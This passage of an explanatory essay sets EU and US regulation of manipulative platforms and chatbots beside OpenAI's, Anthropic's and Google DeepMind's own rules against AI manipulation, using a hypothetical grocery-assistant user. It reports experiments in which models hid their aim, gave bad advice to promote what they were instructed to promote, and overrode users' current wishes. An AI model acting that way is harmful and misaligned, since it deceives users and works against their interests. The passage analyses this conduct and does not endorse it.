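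The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise impair their ability to choose freely. Platforms must also explain the main factors that determine what they recommend. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must offer at least one version of each feed that doesn't rely on profiling. On those platforms, Ruth can switch away from a feed based on her clicks, but the platform doesn't have to make the unprofiled version the default or build a feed from what she says she wants.

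Authorities have begun to enforce these rules. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram to the profiled feed after they chose another. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its blue checkmarks misled people about which accounts it had verified. In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design, including infinite scrolling and autoplay, was addictive enough to break the law. The TikTok case is closest to Ruth's midnight scrolling because it concerns how hard the app is to put down.

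The Commission also wants a Digital Fairness Act to address manipulative design, addictive features and unfair personalization in consumer products generally. It consulted the public in 2025 and scheduled a proposal for the end of 2026. Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so for now the Act gives Ruth no protection.

### Unfairness and deception in the United States

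The United States has no general ban on manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including those that involve AI. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. It is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision.

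Helpful steering would usually pass the unfairness test because it does little injury, which is much the same reason it would usually be lawful under the AI Act. The deception test is harder for Ruth's app to pass. If the app suggested that her basket was her usual order when it had quietly removed the meat, it could be deceptive even if the change was good for her.

The FTC has used these powers, along with a law on online subscriptions, against manipulative interfaces. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. Those practices worked against customers, and a regulator has much less reason to pursue a company whose customers are happy with the result.

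State laws on chatbots mostly address other dangers. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers "companion" chatbots, which can meet people's social needs. If users could mistake the chatbot for a human, operators must make clear that it isn't one. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and, at least every three hours, remind users they know are minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. New York has required similar disclosures and safety procedures since November 2025. Ruth's grocery assistant would probably fall outside both laws, and neither prohibits a chatbot from choosing the hour when she is easiest to persuade.

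California's SB 53 covers the developers of the most powerful models. Belli argues that the law, like the AI Act, depends mainly on companies testing themselves and publishing the results.

### What developers tell their models

Some of AI developers' own rules forbid manipulation that the law allows. In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organizes the spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This aim resembles the case for boosts and fits the view that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning.

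The new text also explains how a model should use memories and earlier conversations to work out what people want. A model that relied too heavily on what Ruth said in January could override what she says now, as the assistants in Yang's experiments did with their users.

*Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. A model that follows this shouldn't decide on its own to steer Ruth's neighbor away from beef for the climate's sake. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, also said that models should avoid steering users to serve an agenda. But in version D the agenda comes from a paying customer, whose instructions the model is supposed to follow within OpenAI's limits.

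Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is more specific. Claude may influence people with evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant, but it must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should suspect that it is manipulating them. These rules draw on three theories of manipulation by covering bypassing reason, hidden influence, and emotions that don't fit the facts. They would rule out version C even though the goal is Ruth's and the harm is small.

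Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behavior systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, causing severe harm on a large scale. Reaching the threshold calls for stronger safeguards. The framework is about how people could misuse a model, so it doesn't cover how a model should talk to Ruth.

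The company's researchers have also tested manipulation on about 10,000 people in Britain, India and the United States, in conversations about public policy, money and health. How often the model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict how much it influenced people, so a developer can't measure the danger just by counting tactics. People may still object to the tactics even when they don't work.

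| Developer's text | Closest theory of manipulation | What a business customer may instruct | What a user can't waive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Bypassing reason | The model's task and behavior, within OpenAI's limits | OpenAI's firm safety boundaries |
| Anthropic's constitution | A mixture of bypassing, hidden influence and faulty emotions | Claude's tasks, persona and restrictions, but not manipulating users against their interests | A short list of absolute limits, mostly on catastrophic harm |
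| Google DeepMind's framework | None, since it is mainly about severe harm | Not addressed | Not addressed |

None of the absolute limits covers everyday nudging. Anthropic lets users ask Claude for blunt or harsh feedback, so Ruth could probably have it tell her plainly that she has broken her resolution. It's less clear that she could authorize it to exploit her tiredness. OpenAI added its guidance on human agency as a default, and earlier versions of the Model Spec let developers and users override most defaults. If that is still true, an employer might be able to weaken this guidance.

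Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. One such difficult case is a polite chatbot that promotes a goal Ruth already holds, when an employer is paying for it to do so.

Models have also done things that these rules seem to discourage. In the fund and bookstore experiments, they promoted what they were instructed to promote, even when that meant giving bad advice or hiding their aim. Both experiments came before OpenAI's latest revision, but publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. If a company broke a specific promise to its users, the FTC could treat that as deception. A general description of how the company hopes its models will behave would be harder to enforce.

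Even a model that followed its rules perfectly might not prevent version C. The grocery company's own software could detect that Ruth gives in at eleven and then prompt the model for a short, truthful reminder about her climate goal. The model would receive a reasonable request and write an honest message, with no information about why the software sends it at eleven.
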